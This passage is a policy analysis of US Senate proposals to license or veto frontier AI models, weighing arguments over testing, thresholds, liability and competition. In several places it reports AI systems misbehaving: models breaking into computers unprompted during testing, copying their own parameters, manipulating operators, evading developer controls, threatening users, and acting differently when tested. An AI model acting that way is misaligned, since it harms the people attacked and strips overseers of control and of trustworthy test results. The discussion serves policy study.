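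The new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would combine two of the framework's options. It would sit in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security. Eight other bodies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have to lend it at least one employee for at least a year. The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay, which might have let the office compete with AI companies for a few specialists. The bill authorized $50 million, a tenth of what the Warren–Graham commission would have received in one year.

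The review would work like this:

1. Within a year of enactment, the office designs a test of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.
2. A developer that wants to release a covered model runs the test itself and sends the office the results with a written notice. The sponsors called this a "take-home test."
3. The under secretary may then open a review, though he or she does not have to. A review must end within 90 days of the office's accepting the notice.
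4. If the review finds that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of these kinds to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its release and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review, which also has a 90-day limit, or appeal to the commerce secretary, who has 90 days to decide.

A company that lost the first review, a second review and an appeal could wait more than nine months for a final answer. The 90-day limit starts to run only when the office accepts the notice, so an understaffed office could gain some time by treating a notice as incomplete.

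MIRI had asked for compulsory outside audits so that laboratories would not be "grading their own homework." Under the bill, the developer would test its model and the office would assess the results, using standard criteria and any additional material it requested. That is better than self-certification, but the office would still depend on how hard the developer had tried to make the model misbehave.

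### A veto in place of a license

The framework would have made release illegal without the regulator's permission. The bill, which does not contain the word "license", would require a test and a notice, then allow release unless the office blocked it. This veto is still a much stronger power than anything in Biden's executive order.

The bill's supporters called this default a "presumption of approval." The phrase appears in the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated it. The bill contains neither the phrase nor a rule for deciding doubtful cases. If the evidence had been evenly balanced, the under secretary could have chosen either way, and a court might have had to decide whether the choice was reasonable.

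The veto has a gap, because the bill does not expressly forbid a developer to release a model while the office is reviewing it. The office could later order the developer to switch off a model running on the developer's own servers, but an order would come too late if the developer had published the parameters, since thousands of people might already have copies. The commerce secretary could probably close the gap with a waiting period, because the bill allows regulations on the timing of the test and the notice.

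Two definitions might also have caused trouble. A covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States," but a model awaiting its first release has no users. To "deploy" a model means to provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer," and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could argue that the model never leaves its custody. A court would probably have rejected both arguments, since accepting them would have exempted nearly every model the sponsors had in mind, but a second draft should still have fixed the wording.

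Only someone who knowingly released a model after the office had prohibited it could have gone to prison. A developer that skipped the test altogether would not have broken that rule, because the office would never have reviewed the model. It would have faced the daily fine and perhaps a court order obtained by the attorney general, so the largest companies could have risked less by skipping the test than by releasing a prohibited model.

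The day after the bill's introduction, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, strongly endorsed it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the bill the first in Congress to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. He argued that it "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation," because it combined default approval and a short deadline with fines and possible jail time. The bill could plausibly provide security against the listed threats if the tests are good. His claim about innovation is harder to accept, because competing laboratories often release new models within a few months of one another, and a company delayed by 90 days could lose much of its lead.

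### The four cases under both texts

Neither text would cover **Case A**, the GPT-4-class model. The sponsors intended this, and described both proposals as limited to models "still yet to be developed."

The proposals would not cover the hiring tool in **Case B** either, even with a lower threshold, because discrimination is outside the remit. An evaluator who found discrimination could do nothing about it.

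Both proposals work best in **Case C**, the very large model that could help a user make a biological weapon. Under the framework, the developer would have to add safeguards during training and could not release the model without a license, which might limit access to vetted customers. Under the bill, the under secretary could prohibit the model's release. The bill also gives the regulator a ground for refusal, that the model poses a risk the developer has not done enough to reduce. Neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor S. 2938 gives the regulator a ground for refusal.

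To measure the risk, the office would compare what a person could do with the model against a baseline of what the same person could do without any covered model. This is a sensible way to deal with information already in libraries, but the person in the baseline could still use smaller models, including open ones. As those improved, the baseline would rise, and a new model that was just as dangerous might show no increase in risk. The bill would give the office no power over the smaller models.

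**Case D**, the model that breaks into other computers unprompted during training or testing, mostly falls outside both texts. The framework would have required the developer to notify the regulator of the training run, but the bill would not. Both would require measures against cyber risks during development, and the bill's definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors," so good tests might have revealed the tendency in advance. But the license and the veto apply only to release. Neither text would require the developer to report a break-in, and a ban on releasing the model would not stop the developer from running it in the laboratory.

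### MIRI's objection to the remit

MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but thought it left out the most important danger. The framework covers misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. MIRI wanted it to also cover what it and several laboratories called risks from model autonomy, in which a model causes harm that no user asked for. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get resources or information, copies its own parameters to another location, or deliberately manipulates its operators.

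MIRI argued that developers understand little about the inside of their models and cannot reliably predict how a general-purpose model will behave in a new situation. It cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. The threats did little damage because the chatbot had limited capabilities, but a more capable model acting on its own could do far more. This could happen even if users meant well, since the behavior does not come from them, and even before release, since the model may act during training or internal use. MIRI therefore recommended testing for autonomy from training onward, and cybersecurity designed both to contain the model and to prevent its theft.

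The objection shows why the "cyber" item on the senators' list does not settle Case D. A test for hacking ability would reveal that the model could break into computers, whoever gave the order, but not whether it was inclined to do so without an order.

MIRI acknowledged that the main difficulty with its own proposal was testing for autonomy. To test for misuse, experts list the most dangerous actions and check whether the model, or a non-expert using it, can carry them out. Testing for autonomy requires finding out everything the model can do, which MIRI thought would take significant new research. A regulator told in 2024 to license models based on their autonomy would have had no reliable test to apply. MIRI said the research should come first, before models became much more capable.

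The senators did not adopt the recommendation. The bill would bar the under secretary from requiring tests for anything except the five listed risks. Apart from its few provisions on red-teaming, the bill addresses only misuse, although Americans for Responsible Innovation announced in MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that it would protect against both "misuse and misalignment."

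### Why the sponsors kept the list short

The sponsors' letter and statements suggest several reasons for a narrow remit. The Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies had all warned about AI and weapons, so a senator who doubted the more speculative fears about AI could still support the framework. The sponsors also wanted American companies to keep their advantage over China and other rivals, and a short list of risks that apply to a few models puts little burden on everyone else. Finally, they hoped to use the framework as a basis for international agreement, which is probably easier to reach on biological weapons than on privacy or bias.

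The senators also had political reasons. They presented the framework as an addition to proposals on other risks, so nobody had to choose between it and a law on deepfakes. They asked for comments so they could write something "that can become law." Their language also became more cautious over the year. In April, Romney spoke of risks "to national security and our humanity at large." In December, he mentioned only national security, and the bill's title referred to American dominance. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* notes that he had earlier placed himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. The change was therefore probably meant to win votes.

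The senators acknowledged that their list might be incomplete. Under the framework, the oversight body would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report on them to Congress. The bill keeps this duty, with the first study due within three years of enactment and another at least every two years. The office could warn Congress about models that escape control, but it could not require anyone to test for the problem until Congress changed the law.

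The studies would have been a slow way to correct a mistake. If the bill had become law in January 2025, the first study would have been due by January 2028, about eighteen months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the office had reported sooner, Congress would still have had to amend the law. The sponsors' choice was defensible in 2024, when tests for misuse were more advanced than tests for autonomy and real examples of dangerous autonomy were minor. MIRI's objection is much stronger after the events of 2026, because one of its examples was a cyberattack that no user requested.

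### The idea after Romney

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists introduction as the only action on the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and AGORA marks the bill as defunct. Romney retired from the Senate in January 2025, and none of his cosponsors appears to have reintroduced the bill.

Its central power has returned in other proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

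Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that also uses a closed list of threats. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model "evading its developer's controls," which is MIRI's concern. Unlike the Romney–Reed list, it omits chemical and nuclear weapons. The draft is also narrower because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and the judge could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The list would cover the model in Case D, but most break-ins would cause too little damage for the government to act.

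## The published arguments for and against licensing

The senators defended their proposals in letters, speeches and short summaries, none of which explains in much depth why a license would work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) made the most careful case for one, from outside Congress. It sets out why frontier models might need special rules and how a government could enforce them. Its 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, note that not all of them endorse every claim.

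Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had attacked the idea a month earlier in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). The white paper also drew a long reply from Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Academic work on whether an agency could run a licensing system came more slowly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, cites the law review article by Guha and colleagues, a paper by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and a legal analysis on the website Lawfare.

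The case for a licensing agency depends on five premises:

1. A frontier model can do some kinds of harm that nobody can undo once the model is out.
2. Tests can find its dangerous capabilities beforehand.
3. The regulator can tell which developers have to apply.
4. Existing agencies and liability law leave a gap.
5. The gain in safety is larger than the damage to competition and to open release.

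A license needs all five. If tests can't find the danger, for example, the regulator can only approve models blindly or refuse them all.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Anderljung and colleagues base the first premise on how easily models spread. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. They soon took the imitation offline because of cost and safety concerns, but the code for rebuilding it stayed on GitHub. Someone could also steal a model before its release, which is one reason the white paper considers licensing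 development as well.

These examples show that models spread, but not that the spread does serious harm. Guha and colleagues doubt the harm in the most commonly cited case, biological weapons. MIT researchers had reported in June 2023 that students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, and that the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offers much the same pointers. They also cite a drug-discovery model, much smaller than those behind chatbots, that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. They recall that in 2010 people feared synthetic biology would soon let amateurs make viruses at home, and the predicted disasters did not follow. If the weak points are laboratories and suppliers of genetic material, even a well-drafted license for language models regulates the wrong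 thing.

The white paper accepts the standard behind this objection. It counts a capability as dangerous only if it significantly adds to the risk people could already pose without the model, and it does not treat any model in use in 2023 as having crossed that line. The two sides therefore disagree less about GPT-4 than about whether to create a regulator before or after a model crosses that line. Comparing a 2023 chatbot with Wikipedia can't settle that question, because Amodei told the Senate he expected the gaps in models' dangerous capabilities to close within two or three years.

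Howard makes a different objection, that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until somebody uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity." The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this argument because they happened while developers were testing their own models. Howard could fairly answer that running a model with tools and a network connection is already a use. But then dangerous use starts inside the laboratory, and a rule that applies only once a customer uses a product comes too late for Case D.

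His argument that regulation can also be irreversible is stronger. He cites leaded gasoline, which solved a real problem with car engines and then took decades to remove because it was profitable. A licensing agency would also acquire staff, clients and defenders. An expiry date, like the seven-year limit in S. 2938, would reduce this risk somewhat.

### Tests before release

The white paper's own evidence casts doubt on the second premise. Anderljung and colleagues want regulation partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing, but some skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, seem to have arrived suddenly as models grew (researchers dispute how sudden this was). Other abilities appear after release. Users discovered that a model solves problems better when they ask it to reason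 step by step, and customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible. These are good reasons to test a model before release, but they also mean that a model that passes may not be safe.

They therefore propose matching the conditions of release to what the tests find:

- If severe risk is very unlikely, even allowing for later improvements, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
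- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the developer limits who can get the parameters and watches the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If the model is dangerous in some uses and safe in others, the developer checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning and prohibits the dangerous uses.
- If the developer can't reduce a severe risk enough, it keeps the model back, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

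After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment, for instance every three months, and would have to be able to withdraw the model quickly. This is sensible for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it doesn't work for an open model, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies.

Guha and colleagues argue that the difficulty starts earlier, with the choice of a standard. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how cars crash. A general-purpose model isn't built for one task, so when training ends its developer may not know all its uses. Models also change often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new application. The FDA has some experience with this, as it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. It has begun to approve certain future updates to such devices in advance, but a device that reads one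 kind of scan is much easier to define than a chatbot.

This objection applies to licensing in general, but it is stronger when the regulator has a broader remit. An agency that had to judge a model's fairness, accuracy and effect on elections would need to foresee nearly every use of the model. The Romney–Reed office would have had a much more definite task because its remit was a short list of dangers.

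Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the comparison with drugs in more detail. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on the results. In a version published by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carpenter (2024) lists several ways frontier AI fits this model badly. The product is hard to define, some risks may be transmissible, and the harms involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. A drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs because thousands of patients take the same pill, but there is no such sample for a catastrophe that has never happened. The paper criticizes approval regulation "simplistically applied," which leaves room for a better-adapted version.

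In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though they had not established that it would. A licensing agency could easily receive a similarly inconclusive result, and the Romney–Reed bill had no rule for deciding doubtful cases. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. Such remarks make good behavior in a test harder to interpret, and Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that models can behave differently in testing and in use. In the incidents of 2026, the tests themselves led to break-ins.

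Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might bring it out a week later. The schemes put to the Senate that require proof of safety, such as Marcus's safety case, therefore depend most heavily on the science of testing. A power to block a model when tests find a dangerous capability depends on it less, which makes that version of the premise easier to defend.

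### Deciding who must apply

If a license covers training, regulators must be able to tell who needs one before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations as one option, more than three months before Biden's order used the same figure. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use beforehand, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. But they were not confident enough to recommend the threshold. They shared MIRI's worry about improving algorithms, and they pointed out that a developer could openly publish a model trained to just under the threshold, which somebody else could then train past it.

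They also suggested fixes. The threshold could fall automatically as newer models did better on standard tests, and light rules could apply to the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below it (from 10^24 or 10^25 operations). Alternatively, the regulator could require licenses only for models it expected to be more capable than the best models known to be safe. This would keep the list of licensed models short, but the regulator would have to predict a model's abilities from its design, and a new algorithm may affect those abilities more than size does.

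Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold can hold for long. Between 2012 and 2019, they write, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper, which means that the cost halved about every 15 months. For language models they use Falcon, one of the best open models of mid-2023. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, and Amazon's lowest hourly price for such a chip was $1.44:

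384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours ≈ 553,000 chip-hours

553,000 chip-hours × $1.44 ≈ $800,000

At Amazon's highest price of $4.10, the same run would have cost about $2.3 million, but big customers pay less, and the authors estimate that it would have cost less than $1 million. They conclude that a license could delay the spread of any given model by "a few years" at most, after which too many people could afford to build it.

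That estimate is plausible. Howard reports that GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train. If the cost of matching it halves every 15 months, it takes between eight and nine years to fall to $1 million. If it halves every eight months, the figure MIRI cited to the senators, it takes a little over four years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss what a government could do with that time. It could stockpile vaccines, make suppliers screen orders for synthetic genes, or repair vulnerable software. Many supporters of licensing want this delay, so the two sides disagree partly about whether four years is a long time.

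The delay may now be much shorter, because open models have been catching up. According to Howard, the best open models in July 2023 matched the cheaper commercial models but were not as good as GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed the comparable o1. By October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of some open models, but even if the real gap is three times as long, a license that covers only closed American models provides a delay of months. A license that also covers open releases could stop an American company from publishing a model but could not stop DeepSeek from training one in China, and Guha and colleagues expect foreign developers to be a main route of evasion.

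Inside the United States, how easily a developer could evade licensing depends on the scale of the computing involved. The national-security think tank CNAS (2023) recommended that the government track the data centers able to train frontier models and have their operators check the identity of large customers. Howard replies that thousands of people could link their gaming computers over the internet, as volunteers already do for scientific projects, and that stopping them would require surveillance built into every chip. He quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who also co-wrote the white paper, as saying that policing people's personal computers would be ethically unacceptable.

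But gaming computers are not much of a threat at 10^26 operations. Even if each one contributed 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, which is generous for machines on home connections, 100,000 of them would need more than a year of continuous work to reach the threshold. The number of machines needed to match any given model falls every year, so Howard's objection will get stronger with time.

Most of these criticisms concern a badly drawn trigger. A threshold that falls over time, a rule for models that are trained further, and coverage of open releases would answer much of the criticism about computing power. Guha and colleagues also object to the trigger in the Warren–Graham bill. OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a license based on the number of users would have come after the breakthrough. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*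 raises the opposite concern, that a license is especially inadequate if it covers only models above a certain capability level. Such a license would leave the hiring tool in Case B to other laws, which is a fault only if the license was supposed to replace them. Foreign development is a harder problem, which no American trigger can fix.

### What existing law would miss

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first. Governments would also protect the places where digital information turns into physical danger, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but he thinks it would be smaller and less invasive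 than controlling the world's computers.

Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, but they doubt that rules for particular sectors are enough. Such rules work on hospitals, banks and other users a regulator can find, but they work badly on criminals and hostile governments, or when a model has an ability that nobody knew about.

Liability has a similar weakness. A person who uses a model to start an epidemic can't pay for the damage, and may not care about being caught. The developer can pay, but as Howard describes the law, the maker of a general-purpose tool is usually not responsible for what other people do with it unless the maker was negligent. In Case C, then, the developer might owe nothing. Even if Congress made developers strictly liable, a company with $10 billion in assets could lose only $10 billion in a disaster that caused $1 trillion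 of damage, so it would have too little reason to guard against one.

The white paper points out that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require government permission in advance. Approval at the development stage is less common, but the paper gives two American examples. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them. The Federal Select Agent Program requires people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. This program closely parallels a development license, since both deal with the danger of having something in a laboratory.

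The fourth premise is fairly strong for catastrophic misuse but weak for hiring, lending or medical devices, where regulators and courts have started using powers they already have.

### A new agency or the existing ones

A gap in the law doesn't prove that Congress should create an agency. Anderljung and colleagues call the choice of regulator very important but deliberately take no position on it.

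Existing agencies have more expertise wherever AI has a definite use. The FDA, for example, approved its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and another 221 in 2023. A central licensing body would have to borrow that expertise or rebuild it. In a 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues warn that an AI "super-regulator" risks redundant, ambiguous or conflicting jurisdiction. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, its regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy.

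These are strong objections to the Blumenthal–Hawley oversight body and the platform commissions. They matter much less for an office that examines only the largest models for a few extreme risks, since no existing agency has that job. The FDA's methods would not transfer easily to such an office. Its median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the agency had cut this to 10.1 months for standard applications, and researchers suspect it did so partly by accepting weaker evidence. Newer models might surpass a frontier model during even a ten-month review.

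The shortage of staff doesn't favor either side, because a new commission and an office in the Commerce Department would compete for the same few specialists, and Congress could offer better pay through either. The workload is a bigger worry. As discussed earlier, Epoch AI projects that about 170 notable models will pass 10^26 operations between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, or about 57 a year. The Romney–Reed bill allowed for 50 specially paid staff, so each would have had roughly one new model a year, before counting updates, renewals and appeals. Staff could manage that workload if the threshold rises, but probably not otherwise.

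Both kinds of regulator are vulnerable to capture. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations, which suggests that professions sometimes seek licensing for their own benefit. A new agency that dealt with only five or six companies, and hired from them, would be especially vulnerable. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring waiting periods before officials can work for companies they regulated, rotating staff between roles, having independent experts regularly review the rules, and giving many interest groups a say. These measures may reduce the problem, but the regulator would still depend on the companies for much of its information.

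Congress would need to give clear powers to whichever body it chose. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how such rules might fare in court, concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The larger legal risks are in administrative law, where a court can review whether the agency had the authority to act, and in procedural due process. The government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that determines what procedure the developer is owed before losing it. An existing agency that tried to license AI under an old statute would be vulnerable to legal challenge, so Congress would have to pass a new law whether it chose an existing agency or created one.

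These arguments seem to favor a small office responsible for a short list of risks, within a department that can borrow specialists from other departments, over a general AI commission. The December 2024 bill proposed something close to this.

### Competition and open release

Every critic cited here worries that a license would protect the companies that already lead. Howard argues that this would also be dangerous. He reasons that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A strict regulator would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, like ChatGPT, while the company's staff kept the full model and could use it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, those insiders could become stronger than governments, and everyone else would have a reason to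 steal the model or take over the company.

Howard then considers two futures. If AI turns out to be merely useful, licensing is an unnecessary burden that society can live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have given a small group control of it. He concludes that licensing would do the most damage in the future it was meant for. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

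Howard's argument is serious, but much of the concentration he describes would happen without licensing. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters private even though no law required it to. Licensing would add to the problem by stopping rivals from openly releasing equally good models and by making it harder for new companies to enter. It would also give the government some power over the insiders, who would otherwise answer mainly to their investors. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse that power, and that licensing risks centralization. They would pair licensing with powers to curb market dominance and with government support for wide access to low-risk systems.

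Narayanan and Kapoor list five dangers of having only a few developers. A flaw in one model would affect thousands of products. Employers using the same model might all reject the same applicant. The developers would have great influence over what counts as acceptable speech, and over people's opinions. Finally, they would have more political power and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. All but the last of these dangers come from many people relying on few models, whether or not developers need a license.

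Other industries give some idea of how licensing could raise costs and limit competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and another that found makers of certain new medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. The research on licensed occupations is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations and lowered the pay of unlicensed workers. But studies of previously unregulated health care jobs found better service after licensing began, and some evidence suggests that stricter requirements bring diminishing improvements. If AI is similar, a few basic requirements would provide most of the benefit, and adding many more would mainly protect incumbents.

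How much a license protects incumbents also depends on the threshold that triggers it. A company that can spend $100 million on training can pay for safety tests, and most startups would not need to apply if the threshold were 10^26 operations. But a fixed threshold would reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Howard would add that a startup hoping to overtake the leaders would need permission just as it became a threat to them. OpenAI's later behavior is weak evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that a license plainly benefits the leading company. Altman called government approval disastrous two years after proposing it, although OpenAI's interests may have changed in between.

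Open release is a harder problem, which a better trigger would reduce but not solve. Howard explains that an open model can't come with the same guarantees as an identical closed one, because anyone can fine-tune the open one for a new purpose. A license that required lasting safeguards would therefore ban the open release of any model with a dangerous capability. That would be a loss, because outside researchers find flaws that a company misses. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models can be an important public good. They compare delaying the open release of the most capable models to keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually issue a fix, while nobody knows how to fix a model so that fine-tuning won't undo the repair.

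The claim that licensing is unenforceable is in some tension with the claim that it would concentrate power, because a license that developers can easily ignore will not keep many of them out of the market. Both claims could still be true if honest small companies obeyed while criminals and foreign laboratories did not, which would be the worst outcome for everyone except the incumbents. Avoiding that outcome depends on enforcement at the data centers, which looks feasible for the largest training runs and gets harder for smaller ones.

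Nobody has measured the two sides of the fifth premise against each other, so whether to accept it depends on how dangerous one expects the next models to be. People will accept some loss of competition and openness if they expect models to make biological weapons much easier to build, but not if they expect only better chatbots. Howard thought there was time to wait, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1 percent. After the progress of the following three years, few people would put it that low.

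### Registration first

Two days after Howard's essay, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a smaller step in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that the public could not see who was responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI, and that the government should start by collecting basic information through a simple registration process. Hadfield had contributed to the white paper and Cuéllar is one of Guha's co-authors, so the idea has support among people who assess licensing quite differently.

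*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, develops a proposal for national governments to keep a central database of frontier models. The database would hold standard commercial information and specific safety information about each model and the companies deploying it. Developers would have to report a qualifying model before its public release. Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated on the paper.

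A registry would be much easier to get right than a licensing system. The government would still have to decide who must report, which raises the same problems as deciding who needs a license, and Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registration may not track risk. But the government wouldn't have to set a standard for approval, and an unreliable test would put an unreliable result in the register instead of leading to a mistaken approval. Small developers would only have to do some paperwork. Guha and colleagues' 2023 brief proposes adding accident reports and government-supervised audits by outside firms, so that officials could learn about the risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing their staff. Their later article suggests trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, before introducing any license.

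The white paper is closer to this position than its critics' replies suggest. It lists registration and reporting among the things a regulator needs, and says that governments could start learning more about frontier development immediately. It considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seem inadequate, and says that licensing could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023. Much of the dispute that summer was therefore about a licensing requirement that its main advocates did not yet want.

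The weakness of starting with registration is that someone has to decide when it is no longer enough. If the developer in Case C registers correctly, the government knows what the model can do and whom to contact, but the developer can still publish the parameters the same day. To prevent this, Congress would have to give an agency the power to block publication, and do so before the first such model was ready, probably while the evidence was still in dispute.

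## What Congress did with the proposals

Congress never voted on any of the five proposals, and no committee marked one up. The Senate referred the three bills to committees, where they stayed until the Congress ended. The two frameworks were not legislation, so the Senate did not refer them. The last row of the table shows, for comparison, a weaker bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

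| Proposal | Committee | Cosponsors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet–Welch bill (S. 1671) | Commerce | Welch | Nothing |
| Warren–Graham bill (S. 2597) | Judiciary | Graham | Nothing |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | None | Joint statement, so none | Hearing on September 12, 2023; no bill |
| Romney–Reed framework | None | Joint statement, so none | Public comments, then S. 5616 |
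| Romney–Reed bill (S. 5616) | Commerce | Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Nothing |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (S. 3312) | Commerce | Seven, from both parties | Committee approval on July 31, 2024; no Senate vote |

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework got a hearing because Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and could call one himself, while the sponsors of the platform bills had to persuade someone else to hold one. The Senate took no action on the Bennet–Welch bill after referring it on May 18, 2023. LegiScan lists Graham as the only cosponsor of Warren's bill, which was pending for 17 months.

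Failure to become law is weak evidence of anything, since nearly all bills fail. Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them became law, about 1.7 percent. If each of the three regulator bills had had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of all three failing would have been:

0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95

Three bills picked at random would very probably have ended the same way. This comparison is rough because many of the 274 laws did minor things, such as naming post offices, and because Congress sometimes passes a bill by adding its text to a larger one, though it did not do so with any of these three.

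A bill's progress in committee is more informative, because a chair who wants a bill can usually arrange a markup. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to a national pool of computing and data, was introduced on July 27, 2023, the same day as the Warren–Graham bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act, on standards and evaluation tools, was introduced on April 18, 2024, two days after the Romney–Reed framework. The Commerce Committee approved both on July 31, 2024, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket (*CREATE AI Act of 2024*, 2024; *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). Neither bill became law, and neither was meant to make companies get permission for anything. The committee had time for AI in 2024 but spent it on bills other than the licensing proposals.

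### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Schumer, who as majority leader decided which bills reached the Senate floor, set up his own process. In June 2023 he launched the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of principles for AI policy, with Rounds, Heinrich and Young. That fall the four senators organized nine AI Insight Forums, which covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, extreme risks and national security. According to Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024), more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society took part. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate group's roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024) names Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg among them.

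Unlike committee hearings, these meetings took place behind closed doors. More importantly, the senators had no bill in front of them and no power to vote on one. At a forum, senators could hear what experts thought of licensing, but they couldn't turn the one-page Blumenthal–Hawley proposal into law.

The group published its 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. It recommends neither a license for frontier models nor a new agency to oversee them. Instead, committees were to examine how existing rules applied to AI and pass related laws, such as a federal privacy law. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024), from the law firm Covington & Burling, says the roadmap "does not propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law." *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit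 guardrails" in it.

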